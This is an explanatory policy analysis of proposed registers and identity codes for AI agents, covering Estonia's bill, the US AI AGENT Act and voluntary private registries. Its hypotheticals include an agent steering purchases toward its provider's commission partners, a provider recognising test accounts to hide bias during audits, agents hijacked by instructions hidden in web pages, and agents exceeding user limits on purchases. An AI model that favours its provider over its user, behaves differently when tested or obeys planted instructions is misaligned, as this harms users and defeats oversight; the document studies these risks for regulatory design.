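The EU and Chinese registers usually name the company that supplies an agent but not the person using it. Estonia plans to record the user. Under a bill its cabinet approved on 12 November 2026, people could register a code for an AI agent that acts in their name, and an authority could use the code to look up whose agent it was. Estonia is a natural place to try this because its residents already use a state-issued electronic identity to file taxes, sign contracts and vote. The plan has drawn strong criticism, including from a company that helped build the country's digital services.

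### From the announcement to the bill

On 17 June 2026, at a meeting of the AI advisory board Eesti.ai, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed the idea of giving AI agents digital identities. The Estonian government's press release, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), describes "AI ID codes" for agents acting on behalf of people, companies or organisations. Users would be able to restrict an agent to viewing data or preparing a document, for example, or cap how much it could spend. Michal wanted people to be able to use an AI assistant without giving it access to all their rights, services and data. The press release does not give a start date or specify who would bear the loss if an agent exceeded its limits.

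Some coverage made the plan sound even larger. ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs* described agents having their own state-recognised identities. Gizmodo's *Estonia Is Giving AI Agents ‘Personal Identification Codes’* reported that Estonia planned to give every agent a code and hoped to track what agents do across the internet.

In October, Liina Vahtras, the minister of economic affairs and industry, put forward a draft law that was much more modest. Registering a code would be voluntary, and only individuals could do so, for one agent each. The consultation lasted 12 days, according to Pruul's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах* (2026) in the business newspaper Delovye Vedomosti. Practitioners, lawyers and public bodies criticised the draft, while the other ministries did not comment. No ministry had approved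 it by the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises a report by the public broadcaster ERR. The only government body that had approved it was the State Chancellery, which supports the prime minister and had published the June announcement. The ministries' silence may reflect the short time they had to examine a new kind of register as much as disagreement.

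The cabinet approved the bill all the same. According to Pruul's report on that decision, supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt. The bill must still pass three readings in the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament. Cabinet approval is the latest reported step, so the code remains a proposal. Time is short because Estonia holds a parliamentary election in March 2027, and bills that the outgoing parliament has not passed normally lapse.

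### A number that leads to a person

Every Estonian resident has an 11-digit personal identification code. It is not a secret, and people give it to doctors and employers. A stranger cannot log in as someone else with the code alone, because logging in also requires an ID card or one of its phone-based equivalents, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID. The ID card contains two secret keys, one for logging in and one for signing documents, and each has its own PIN.

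The agent code would be another number of this kind. A person would register it, and a shared register would link it to them. When the agent used an online service, the code would let the service recognise that it was dealing with software, and an authority could check the register to see whom the agent was acting for. The code would provide less than a delegation credential, which carries the principal's signature and a list of what the agent may do.

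The link to a person is the strongest part of the design. Unlike a wallet in ERC-8004, the code would be linked to someone whose identity the state has already established. If that person dropped one agent and registered another, both agents would be linked to the same person.

It is less certain what else the code would do. Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia's Code for AI* that the bill amends the Public Information Act, which covers access to official information and the state's databases. Other Estonian laws set the rules on who can bind another person to a contract and who pays for damage. This suggests that the bill creates a database entry and leaves those rules unchanged. Mari would presumably be as responsible for her agent as she is now.

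The limits promised in June depend on further work, including a project of the Estonian Information System Authority, which runs much of the country's digital infrastructure. The project page, *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, explains that the identity initiative deals with how a person or business grants authority to an agent, while this project deals with how a public service checks that authority. The project separates permission to read, to submit and to sign. Permission to read Mari's tax records should not let an agent submit her tax return, and an agent that may submit the return may still need her to sign it.

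Mari should also be able to withdraw a permission and stop any further action under it. This is harder than deleting an entry, because every service that accepts agents would have to check her permissions each time or receive notice of the change.

The project has a budget of 1 million euros and runs until April 2028. Its pilot will test a single service process. If parliament passes the bill soon, people may be able to register codes for agents well before public services have a common way to find out what those agents are allowed to do.

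### Why only one agent each

The government presents the restriction to individuals as a first stage, after which it will assess how the system works and consider further steps. Starting this way is practical because individuals can register an agent with the electronic identity they already have. For a company, the register would also have to establish who may appoint an agent in its name and what happens to the agent when that person leaves. Several agents per person would need separate permissions, and the state has not yet finished a system for checking them. The restriction also addresses the complaint that a register of agents would be impossibly large, since Estonia has fewer than 1.5 million people.

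However, it excludes many of the uses that made the plan attractive. In June, Michal's examples of what agents would do were compiling reports, preparing declarations and dealing with information systems, and businesses do a lot of this work. The small firm could not register its purchasing agent, and the 30-person company could not register the office agent it uses to book travel and assess job applicants.

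A director could try to get round this by registering the firm's agent as a personal one. The register would then name the director as the agent's principal, although the agent acts for the firm. If the agent ordered goods that the firm could not pay for, the supplier might pursue the director, and the two might disagree about whether the code had made the director a party to the deal. The wrong entry could leave both of them worse off than having no register.

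One agent per person will also be too few for some people. Suppose Mari has one agent for travel and another for her taxes. She can register the travel agent and let the other work without a code, or use the same code for both. If they share a code, a log of it would not show which agent had acted, as with a shared API key. The limit is also hard to apply to an agent that divides its work among several others, because somebody would have to decide whether they all count as one agent.

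### Cybernetica's objections and the minister's reply

The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that Daily Baltic describes as an architect of Estonia's e-government. In 11 pages of comments, the company called the draft incomplete, contradictory and poorly prepared, warned that it could be dangerous in its current form, and advised the ministries not to approve it. Cybernetica supplies the technology behind Smart-ID, so it knows the subject well and has a commercial interest in strong authentication.

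Its development manager, Arne Ansper, told ERR that registration alone would not make an agent secure. The agent would also need strong authentication and a means of signing, both comparable in security to an ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. If the agent were less secure than these and its user gave it broad authority, overall security could fall.

An account is no safer than the easiest way into it. Suppose a thief has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of getting into Mari's tax account by defeating her ID card, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting in through her agent, perhaps by hiding instructions on a web page the agent reads. Adding the agent raises the yearly risk from 1 in 100,000 to about 101 in 100,000, even though her ID card is as secure as before.

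The government could answer that many people have already opened the second route by logging in and letting an agent work in their browser, where it can do whatever they can. An agent limited to viewing data would be safer, because a thief who hijacked it could read Mari's tax return but not file a false one. This is a good answer if services enforce the limits. It fails if the code is introduced before they do, especially if official approval encourages cautious people to give agents powers they would otherwise have withheld.

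Vahtras replied differently, saying that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, not give agents identities of their own. This addresses any worry that Estonia is turning software into a legal person. It also suggests that Cybernetica is asking too much of the code, since a label that only marks something as software does not need the security of an ID card.

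The government expects more from the code than a label can provide. According to Pruul, its stated aims include ensuring that an agent's actions are secure, controllable and linked to a particular person. If a service uses the code to decide whose data to show, the code serves as a credential, and Ansper's demand for strong authentication applies. If no service uses it this way, the code is fairly harmless but cannot control anything.

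Even as a label, the code would identify as software only the agents that present it. An agent that works in Mari's browser without presenting it looks like Mari, so a service could not conclude from a missing code that a human was there. Vahtras's distinction would become reliable only if agents had to use codes and services could detect agents that did not.

Estonia's data protection regulator has also questioned what an entry in the register could prove, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system*. An entry can show that Mari registered an agent, but not by itself that this agent sent a particular request, because Mari or a thief might have supplied the number. Proving that would take a signature made with a secret key that only the agent could use, which is close to what Ansper asked for.

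### An agent that buys a flight

To explain why agents need state regulation, Vahtras gave the example of an agent that looks for a cheaper flight, chooses a seat and pays. The user may have to give it credit card details, which creates a security risk.

Suppose Mari asks her agent to book a Friday flight to Paris for no more than 200 euros, and it buys a non-refundable ticket for Saturday at 340 euros. Consumers in the EU can cancel many online purchases within 14 days, but not airline tickets. The table shows how much the code would help the others involved.

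| | What the code could show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | That software made the booking, if the airline's website reads the code | That Mari wanted to fly on Friday for at most 200 euros |
| Bank | That an agent started the payment, if the payment message carries the code | Whether Mari agreed to pay 340 euros |
| Court | Who registered the agent | What Mari told the agent, and why it bought the wrong ticket |

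The airline already has Mari's name because she is the passenger. The code would be useful because it would show that software had made the booking, and a careful airline might then ask her to confirm the date before issuing the ticket. An airline based outside Estonia may see little reason to adapt its website to the code. A later section discusses the problem of recognition across borders.

The bank is better placed to prevent the mistake. EU rules generally require it to have customers confirm online card payments, for instance with a PIN on their phone, and the request shows the amount. Mari would then see the 340 euros and could refuse, though the rule has exceptions and people often approve such requests without reading them. She could also have given the agent a virtual card with a 200-euro limit, which many banks offer and which would have blocked the purchase without any register.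 An Estonian working group favours this general approach in *Kratt Nation*, a paper named after a servant in Estonian folklore that its master builds out of household objects. According to ComplexDiscovery, the group argues that an agent's limits should be built into the systems that receive its actions.

If the payment goes through, Mari and her bank may disagree about whether she authorised it. She gave the agent her card details and told it to buy a ticket. The code would confirm that she had an agent, which neither side disputes. A card company can settle the matter in its customer terms. The Executive Brief's *Estonia plans digital IDs for AI agents to prove who acted* reports that American Express has said it will in future protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error, provided the agent has sent it the customer's authenticated purchase intent. The condition matters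 because a promise of refunds also gives customers who regret a purchase a reason to blame their agents. The company could detect a false claim from a record of what Mari asked for, but not from a record that she owned an agent.

A court would face the same gap. The register would help if Mari denied that the agent was hers, but she admits it and says that it disobeyed her. The court would need her instruction and the agent's logs, which the provider probably holds.

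The code might even weaken Mari's position. As with the order for 5,000 euros, the airline could argue that her own conduct led it to believe the agent had authority to buy the ticket. Registering an agent with the state looks like such conduct, particularly if the airline can see the code but not the 200-euro limit. A register that also displayed the limit would protect her better, but it would also show every airline how much she was prepared to pay.

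The code would be least useful if Mari's agent broke into the airline's reservation system, because the Estonian authorities could look her up only if the agent had left its code behind.

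## The AI AGENT Act in the United States

The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would require the largest online platforms to admit an agent if the company behind it had registered with the FTC. Registered agents would have to put their users' interests first. A company could still sell an unregistered agent, but the platforms could refuse to admit it. Estonia's plan, by contrast, may give a foreign airline or shop little reason to adapt its website to agents' codes.

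Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, is the sponsor of the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act. The bill's official purpose is to promote competition and make it easier for consumers to switch between online services. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner warns in *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation* (2026) that dominant platforms could restrict rival agents or steer users towards their own products. The register is therefore part of a competition measure, which helps explain why it covers only some agents.

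### From the discussion draft to S. 5051

Warner has pursued this idea since 2019 through versions of the ACCESS Act, which would let people appoint an outside service to manage their social media accounts. Congress has not passed it. He published a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026, asked for comments, and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that he cited the breach of Hugging Face in support of the bill, although his draft predates the breach and no consumer had authorised OpenAI's agents.

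The draft and S. 5051 seem to differ little. Both have the same official title and are 25 pages long, and Davis Wright Tremaine's description of S. 5051 matches the draft on every main component. Smaller details may have changed, such as a 14-day deadline that the draft put in square brackets, which usually means the drafters have not settled on a figure.

The U.S. Senate record of the bill's introduction lists Warner as the only sponsor. The latest recorded step is the bill's referral to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

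The AI AGENT Act's prospects are uncertain. At the start of October, a Republican objection blocked a Warner bill on AI safety, apparently a different one (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Some Republicans do want rules for agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for new AI regulation at a hearing on 30 September, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. But Hawley was promoting a planned bill that would make technology firms liable for attacks by their agents, and such a law could work without a register.

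### How a provider would register

The U.S. Senate's discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) applies to custodial user agents, which it defines as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf, in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A large online platform is a consumer service with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in at least one month of the past year. It could be a shop, a social network, a personal finance service or an AI service, so a popular chatbot might also count.

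A start-up that sells a shopping agent must register with the FTC before the agent can use a large platform's interface for agents. Anyone who writes an agent purely for personal use also counts as a provider and must register. The FTC may let providers register by self-attestation, declaring themselves that they meet the terms. The FTC or an approved certifier then has 180 days to evaluate the registration.

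The draft requires registration before access but does not say that the evaluation must also come first. Read literally, it would let a dishonest provider attest, connect to every large platform, and operate for up to six months before anyone examined it. That would undercut one purpose of the register, which the Office of Sen. Mark Warner describes in its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* as keeping out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, such as "This Is Your Digital Life", the app connected with Cambridge Analytica. The FTC could require evaluation first, but then honest start-ups might wait six months to open.

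As in the EU and China, the entry covers a company and its product, not each running agent or the person using it. Credentials would link the entry to both. The FTC would have to write rules that let a platform verify that a request is made on a user's behalf. NIST would have to find or develop standards for delegation credentials with limited scope, for checking an agent's registration, and for revoking permission in real time. The credentials could resemble the tokens designed by South and colleagues. The register would also identify a company that had accepted duties and could lose something if its agents broke them.

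### Approved certifiers

The FTC may also approve independent certification bodies. Each must publish standards at least as strict as the duties in the bill and periodically reassess the agents it has certified. If the start-up obtains a certificate and keeps it in good standing, the law presumes that its agent complies with the duties, and anyone who disagrees must produce evidence that it doesn't.

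The legal benefit of a certificate may be modest, because the FTC normally has to prove a violation anyway. But a certificate could still be very useful in practice, because an agency with limited staff is likely to look first at providers without one, and customers may prefer an agent that somebody has checked.

Private certifiers can hire engineers more easily than a government agency, and several could review applications at once. But TRUSTe's website privacy seals, described earlier, show what can happen when certifiers depend on fees from the companies they judge. The draft bars any certifier that a single provider or platform owns or controls, or that gets most of its revenue from one. A certifier that got a third of its income from each of three clients would pass this test, although all its money came from companies seeking certificates. The draft also has no rule for withdrawing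 approval from a careless certifier, though the FTC might address this in its regulations. Nor does it make certifiers liable for harm done by agents they should have rejected.

### Duties that no contract can remove

A custodial user agent must not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person. The agent may use personal data only as far as its service requires, and never for advertising, profiling or sale. It may hand its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission, and the second agent then owes the same duties. It must keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request, unless the user has told it to delete them.

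These resemble fiduciary duties, which the law imposes on trustees, lawyers and others who manage someone else's affairs. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, traces them to a proposal by the scholars Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain to make online platforms "information fiduciaries". Platforms would have had to handle users' data somewhat as doctors and lawyers handle confidences, but Congress never adopted that proposal either.

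Warner's bill is in one respect stricter than the ordinary law, which usually allows divided loyalty if the clients consent. Under the draft, no contract, terms of service or form of consent can waive or limit an agent's duties. For example, a shopping agent's terms of service could not entitle it to work for the shops.

The AI AGENT Act is awkwardly drafted on who owes these duties. The 2025 U.S. Senate text of the ACCESS Act defines a "custodial third-party agent" as an entity that a user has authorised, so the duties there would fall on a company. In the AI AGENT Act, the agent is software, which cannot pay a fine or appear in court. The draft lists the agent, rather than its provider, among those who may file a complaint with the FTC. To hold the company responsible, the draft requires the provider to take reasonable measures to keep its agents compliant and attributes a "pattern or practice"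 of violations to the provider.

The Act leaves some doubt about whether a provider can be removed for a single serious mistake by its agent. One clause requires the FTC to set up procedures for removing a provider that offers an agent that "has violated" the duties, which suggests that one violation is enough. Another clause attributes violations to the provider only when they form a pattern, and the summary from Warner's office refers to repeat violations. A start-up that had taken reasonable care could therefore argue that one disastrous purchase by its agent was not a violation by the start-up.

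Removal ends a provider's right to use platforms' interfaces for agents. The FTC could also seek fines, and it would have to count each affected user as a separate violation. The maximum civil penalty for breaking an FTC rule is more than 50,000 dollars per violation, so a breach affecting 1,000 users could in theory cost a provider over 50 million dollars. Courts can set far lower amounts, but the risk is large enough to matter to a company with many customers. A tiny company with nothing to lose could close. The draft does not say whether the owners of a closed company could then register a new one, and self-attestation would make that easy unless the FTC's rules required applicants to disclose earlier removals. This is the same problem as identity shedding on ERC-8004, although the FTC could at least ask who owned the new company.

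### Access as the reward for registering

In return, the start-up's agent would get access that a platform could otherwise refuse. Every large platform would have to maintain an interface through which users' agents could shop, post or change settings on the same terms as users. A platform with its own agent would have to give competing agents equally good access. The platform could set usage limits and charge for heavy use, such as checking a price thousands of times an hour, but the charge would have to be proportionate to its costs and risks.

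The draft limits the reasons for which a platform may refuse an agent.

| Reason for refusal | What the draft requires of the platform |
|---|---|
| The provider has not registered | Nothing further |
| The agent has repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity | Nothing further |
| The customer has withdrawn consent | The withdrawal must follow a method set by the FTC |
| The agent fails the platform's privacy or security standards | The platform must file the standards with the FTC, report and explain the refusal, and give the provider 14 days to fix the problem |

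A provider that fails the security standards can appeal to the FTC, which can order the platform to grant access if the refusal was arbitrary or lacked support. A platform also breaks the law if its interface redesign unreasonably excludes agents.

Providers might register voluntarily to protect their sales. Suppose the start-up has 100,000 subscribers who each pay 5 dollars a month, or 6 million dollars a year in total. If half would cancel when the agent could no longer shop on the large platforms, losing access would cost the start-up 3 million dollars a year. It would then register even if compliance cost 500,000 dollars a year, and officials would not have to search for it.

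If the start-up also earns 4 million dollars a year by selling its users' shopping histories, registration would end those sales and bring the total cost of registering to 4.5 million dollars, so the start-up would do better not to register. The incentive to register is therefore weakest for the providers whose conduct the duties are meant to change. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties to push providers towards subscriptions, flat fees and sponsorship by companies. Providers that keep selling data would not have guaranteed access, which may limit their growth.

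Opening large networks by law has some precedent. Goodman points to the Federal Communications Commission's 1968 Carterfone decision, which made telephone monopolies let customers attach other companies' devices to the network. Later rules let people keep their phone numbers when they changed companies. Both helped competitors enter the market. The EU's Digital Markets Act is a closer but less encouraging comparison. It requires the largest platforms to work with other companies' services, but Goodman writes that these interoperability rules have proved difficult to enforce against Meta and Apple.

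The reward also depends on platforms keeping unregistered agents out, but the draft says only that they "may" do so. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* notes that the FTC could not bar platforms from using providers that fail its standards. The summary from Warner's office goes further, stating that only registered agents will be able to access large platforms. The draft makes registration a condition of using the interface but does not require the platform to check it.

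An unregistered agent could also avoid the interface by working inside the user's browser. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address this arrangement and instead assumes that agents will use a separate interface. If platforms cannot tell a browser agent from its user, its provider gets most of the benefit of registration without the duties. A provider might argue that its agent is not a custodial user agent, because the definition covers only agents that deal with platforms transparently.

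### A shopping agent that favours its provider's partners

Suppose the start-up has registered and its agent has a certificate. A user asks the agent to buy a particular pair of headphones on a large platform. One seller charges 165 dollars. Another charges 180 dollars and pays the start-up a commission of 8 per cent, or 14.40 dollars. The agent buys from the second seller, so the user pays 15 dollars more than necessary.

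This breaks the duty of loyalty, and the start-up could not defend itself by pointing to a disclosure in its terms. The bill directly addresses the problem Lee describes, in which the company behind an agent quietly influences what it does for its user. It does not ban commissions, but Warner's office says links that pay a commission may be acceptable if the agent does not put its own interests ahead of the consumer's. If both sellers had charged 165 dollars, the agent could probably have chosen the one that paid a commission.

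Now suppose the user asks only for "good headphones", and the agent buys a $180 pair from a partner when a $165 pair with slightly worse reviews is available. Goodman observes that shoppers weigh price against quality, status, ethics and appearance, often without stating how much each matters. An agent has to infer these preferences, and it may be hard to tell a plausible mistake from favouritism.

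The user's right to see the records would help only a little. The records would show what the agent did, such as which pages it opened and what it bought, but they would not have to show why it preferred one seller. The agent's own explanation might not reveal the reason either, because Goodman doubts that current systems can reliably explain their own reasoning. Most users will not compare prices again after paying an agent to do it for them.

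A regulator or certifier can learn more by testing many purchases, without examining the model's internals. It could give the agent 1,000 shopping tasks, with the start-up's partners having the best offer in half of them. An unbiased agent's mistakes should favor partners about as often as competitors, so it would choose partners about 500 times and rarely more than 530. If it chose them 600 times, the start-up would need to explain the difference, even if each purchase looked defensible on its own.

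The method could wrongly suggest bias, since partners may supply better product descriptions that would attract an unbiased agent as well. It could also miss bias if a dishonest provider recognised the test accounts and treated them fairly. Sellers can also steer agents. Davis Wright Tremaine expects them to write pages designed to influence agents, and some may hide instructions in those pages. An agent influenced in this way has not been disloyal. It is hard to say whether it has been imprudent, because an ordinarily prudent person would not obey instructions hidden in a web page but would usually not see them either.

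If the tests revealed favouritism, the FTC could fine the start-up and remove it from the register. Large platforms could then refuse its agents, though a partner platform that profited from the steering would have little incentive to do so.

### An unregistered agent on a small site

Suppose a different company offers an unregistered agent, which visits a garden-supply shop with 40,000 customers and orders ten times as many bulbs as its user wanted. The bill would hardly affect this purchase. The shop is far too small to count as a large platform, so it can block any agent it likes. An agent that deals only with such shops does not meet the definition of a custodial user agent and has none of the duties of one. The FTC could still use its existing general powers if the provider had deceived its customers. Otherwise the parties would rely on the contract and agency law described earlier.

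The draft is less clear about a registered agent on the same site. It forbids a custodial user agent from mismanaging its user's "online interactions" and "electronic commerce decisions" but doesn't say that these must take place on a large platform. A user could argue that the duties apply wherever the agent shops. The provider could answer that its software was acting as a custodial user agent only while it dealt with a large platform. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence that says where the duties apply.

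Small shops might still benefit indirectly. If most providers registered to reach the large platforms, and NIST's standards made registration easy to check, the garden shop could decide to accept only registered agents. It would then get some protection without paying for the scheme. But its website software would have to include the check, and neither the shop nor its software supplier would have any duty to use it.

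The threshold of 50 million customers makes sense for a competition law, because a shop with 40,000 customers cannot dominate the market for agents. But a badly behaved agent can harm a small shop as much as a large one, and the small shop is less likely to have security staff.

It is also unclear whether the small firm with the purchasing agent could use the scheme. The draft's heading refers to an "individual's" right to appoint an agent, but the text gives the right to each "end user". In *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), the Office of Sen. Mark Warner says customers need real choices among agents "whether they be individuals or businesses". If courts followed that statement, the firm could appoint an agent on a large platform, which it could not do under Estonia's plan.

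### Technology and deadlines

Goodman argues that the bill relies on technology that does not yet exist, including reliable records of what an agent did and why, a dependable way for users to withdraw consent, and better security than today's agents have. Even a willing provider may be unable to fully control an agent over a long task, because an early error can affect every later step. When several agents work together, it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to one of them.

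Part of this objection does not apply to the draft, which requires records of an agent's actions but not its reasons. Software can record that an agent opened a page and placed an order. Credentials with limits and expiry dates also already exist, as the design by South and colleagues shows. Keeping an agent loyal to its user is much harder, but the draft requires only reasonable measures from the provider. Goodman herself does not consider prematurity a decisive objection. She thinks a law can push companies to develop auditing methods if public institutions are strong enough to support the work.

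The timetable is a more practical worry. Platforms must publish documentation for their interfaces within 120 days of the bill becoming law, but NIST's standards are not due until 180 days, so platforms might have to publish before they know which standards to follow. NIST's existing project on agent identity has not got past the comment stage. The FTC has a year to write its main regulations, and the Act as a whole takes effect when those regulations appear or after a year, whichever is sooner. If the FTC were late, the duties would begin without rules on how to register.

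### The FTC's capacity and independence

The FTC would have to run the register, approve certifiers, assess compliance regularly, hear complaints, review platforms' fees and decide appeals. Because people who run their own agents count as providers, there could be many registrations. If 10,000 hobbyists registered in the first month, the FTC and its certifiers would have to evaluate about 80 of them every working day to finish within 180 days.

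Uniform terms for personal agents could reduce the work, since a person who runs an agent only for herself has no customers to betray. Certifiers could do much of the rest. Appeals are harder to delegate, and the draft sets no deadline for deciding them, so a start-up that a large platform had excluded might run out of money before it won.

Goodman also doubts that the FTC is independent enough for the job. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to dismiss members of independent commissions. Whoever controls the register can cut a provider off from every large platform at once, which is much more serious than a fine. An administration could use that power against a company it disliked, or not use it against one it favored.

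The draft contains some protection against political pressure. The FTC may remove a provider only for breaking the listed duties, and the provider could ask a court to review the decision. Certificates from private bodies would make a baseless removal harder to defend. But the FTC chooses the certifiers, a court case takes time, and a company can rarely compel a regulator to act against its competitor. Neither kind of pressure has an easy remedy, and other compulsory registers run by a government agency would have the same problem.

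### Platforms' security

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a platform that must open an interface to outside agents gives attackers another way in. Criminals could attack a registered provider and use its agents to reach thousands of accounts. The repeated-fraud rule may also seem to excuse a first offence.

Agents already use these platforms through ordinary logins. A separate entrance lets the platform identify them as software, limit the number of requests they make, and block one agent without locking out the customer. A platform can immediately refuse an agent that fails the security standards, even on a first offence. The provider then has 14 days to fix the problem while the agent remains blocked.

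A platform could use the same power to protect its own agent by setting demanding security standards and rejecting every rival for failing them. Publishing the standards and the reports on refusals would make this easier to detect, since outsiders could see how often a platform rejected competing agents. The FTC would still need staff who could judge whether a technical requirement was a real precaution or an excuse to exclude competitors.

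### Who pays for a wrong order

Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the bill does not settle when an agent can bind its user to a contract, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent exceeds its authority. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books a far more expensive one than she expected, the agent may have broken its duty to follow her reasonable expectations, but that breach does not determine whether the hotel can keep the money.

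The draft gives her a way to complain but no right to sue under the Act. Another bill in Warner's package lets survivors of sexual abuse sue when somebody uses their likeness in AI-generated images, so the omission may be deliberate. The FTC can ask a court to order refunds when a company breaks one of its consumer protection rules, and violating the Act would count as breaking such a rule. This could help if thousands of customers had lost money in the same way, but the FTC is unlikely to go to court over one hotel bill.

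People who never authorised the agent have even less protection. The agent's duties are to its user, so it could perform all of them while harming somebody else. In the Australian fitness-class case, the agent was arguably doing what its user had asked. The person it allegedly removed from the class would have no right to see its records, and the user could tell the agent to delete them. Providers also don't have to carry insurance or set money aside.

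The draft assigns part of this problem to a working group of financial, security and law enforcement agencies. The group would propose ways to keep agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake" from harming businesses and the government.

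## Voluntary registers backed by disclosure, bonds and insurance

Several proposals would encourage registration of agents without waiting for a law such as the AI AGENT Act. They would reward it with benefits like cheaper insurance, some protection from liability, or access to businesses that turn unknown agents away. Private organisations could start these registers sooner than a legislature could, but a deployer who expects to cause trouble could choose not to register.

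### A number plate for agents

In August 2026, Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, hosted a two-day workshop for 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the register the participants designed. A private registry would link each agent to a principal with legal existence and issue a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, which the agent would show to the businesses it deals with. Like a number plate, the identifier would mean little by itself, but the registry could match it to the principal's name.

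In existing login standards, "pairwise" means that each website receives a different identifier for the same user, so that websites cannot combine their records. A car's license plate, by contrast, is the same for everyone who sees it. If agents' identifiers were pairwise, two suppliers cheated by the same agent would see unrelated identifiers, and only the registry could connect them. Competitors could not work out what an honest firm buys, but victims would have trouble finding one another.

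A second record, the agent profile, holds what a counterparty may want to know before agreeing to a deal. Its standard fields are the principal's identity, what the agent may do and who approved it, and a "bill of materials" that lists the agent's provider, the underlying models and the tests they have undergone. Other fields depend on the trade and might include the agent's goals.

Checking is optional, so a shop selling a 20-dollar cable might ignore the identifier, and a wholesaler might confirm only that it exists. A bank asked to move 200,000 dollars could ask for the principal's name and proof of authority. Sometimes a counterparty needs only the answer to a specific question. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a Gradient Institute report prepared for the Australian government, describes certified claims, such as "sufficient funds", that an agent can present without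 revealing the account balance.

Hadfield and colleagues write that the scheme needs no new legislation or government body, because existing and proposed standards support this kind of disclosure. It does need a registry that businesses trust. According to Blycha and colleagues, the Gradient Institute found that the technical standards for such credentials are mature, but that no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials to agents and no single operator has the standing to build one.

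### From a complaint to a name

Suppose an agent hires a small translation bureau online, downloads the finished manuals, and leaves an invoice for 5,000 euros unpaid. The bureau has no delivery address and knows the customer only by its identifier. The proposal says that the registry, or a neutral third party holding the data in escrow, would disclose the principal through due process if the agent had caused harm. In practice, that could work as follows:

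1. The bureau finds the identifier in its order record and sends the registry the order and the invoice.
2. The registry confirms that the identifier was valid on the day of the order but withholds the name.
3. The bureau applies to a court, with evidence that it delivered the work and nobody paid.
4. The court orders the registry to disclose the principal's name and address. It might add the limits on the agent's authority, but leave out the rest of the profile.
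5. The bureau demands payment from the principal and can sue if the principal refuses.

Courts can already order a cloud company to identify a customer, so the third and fourth steps are not new. With a registry, however, the bureau knows whom to ask, and the registry should have kept the principal's name. Legal fees could still exceed 5,000 euros. A registry could lower the cost by forwarding complaints to the principal, and by requiring principals to agree at registration that it may release their names if they ignore a complaint for 30 days. It would then have to guard against false complaints from people who only want to unmask a competitor.

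Tracing the principal can also fail. The bureau cannot send an identifier it never recorded, and the court order may produce a false name if the registry accepted whatever the principal typed in. The workshop's design does not specify how thoroughly a registry must check names.

### A public name for companies

For companies, the legal entity identifier could make the court order unnecessary. It is a 20-character code that belongs to one organisation, and anyone can look it up in a free database to find the organisation's official name and address. Banks and regulators already use it to identify parties to financial transactions. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) manages the system.

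GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) explores how a digitally signed version of the code could support "Agent Mandate Credentials", which would prove which organisation an agent belongs to and what that organisation has authorised it to do. If the translation bureau's customer had used one, the bureau could have read the company's name before starting work.

GLEIF expects agents to work in groups and often to exist only briefly. A company might need credentials for 40 sub-agents that finish a job in ten minutes, which is hard to arrange if an outside body must approve each one. The outside body could instead verify the company once and let it issue mandates to its own agents. Counterparties would then have to rely on what the company says about each agent, but they would know which company to hold accountable for those claims.

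A public name removes the privacy that the pseudonymous identifier protects, since every supplier can see who is buying. A registry could combine the two by linking the company's legal entity identifier (LEI) to the pseudonym and showing the LEI only to banks. Private individuals cannot obtain an LEI for their personal affairs, so they would need some other proof of identity. An LEI also does not show whether a company can pay, since even a shell company can have one.

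### Three tiers of registration

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes a blockchain-based register that also deals with payment. He borrows from company law, in which registration creates a legally recognised entity. Deployers could choose among three tiers, which Blycha and colleagues describe in some detail.

| Tier | What the deployer provides | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Enough to give the agent a unique identifier | Courts and regulators can refer to a particular agent |
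| Standard | The agent's function, responsible deployer, data permissions and degree of autonomy | Legal protections that reward the deployer for registering |
| Full | A surety bond and a Ricardian contract | Money for claimants and a procedure for settling disputes |

A Ricardian contract is a legal agreement that both people and software can read. The deployer posts the bond through a smart contract, so it cannot quietly spend the money before a claim arrives.

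The main reward for registering is limited liability, which caps what a deployer can lose if its agent causes harm. Shareholders have this protection when a company fails, though courts can sometimes "pierce the veil" and make them pay, for instance if they used the company to commit fraud. Werbach would keep this power as a backstop.

A private registry could not grant limited liability on its own. It could write a liability cap into contracts with businesses that deal with the agent, but the cap would not bind a stranger who never agreed to it and whose computer the agent damages. Registration could be voluntary for deployers, but a legislature or the courts would have to provide its main benefit, limited liability.

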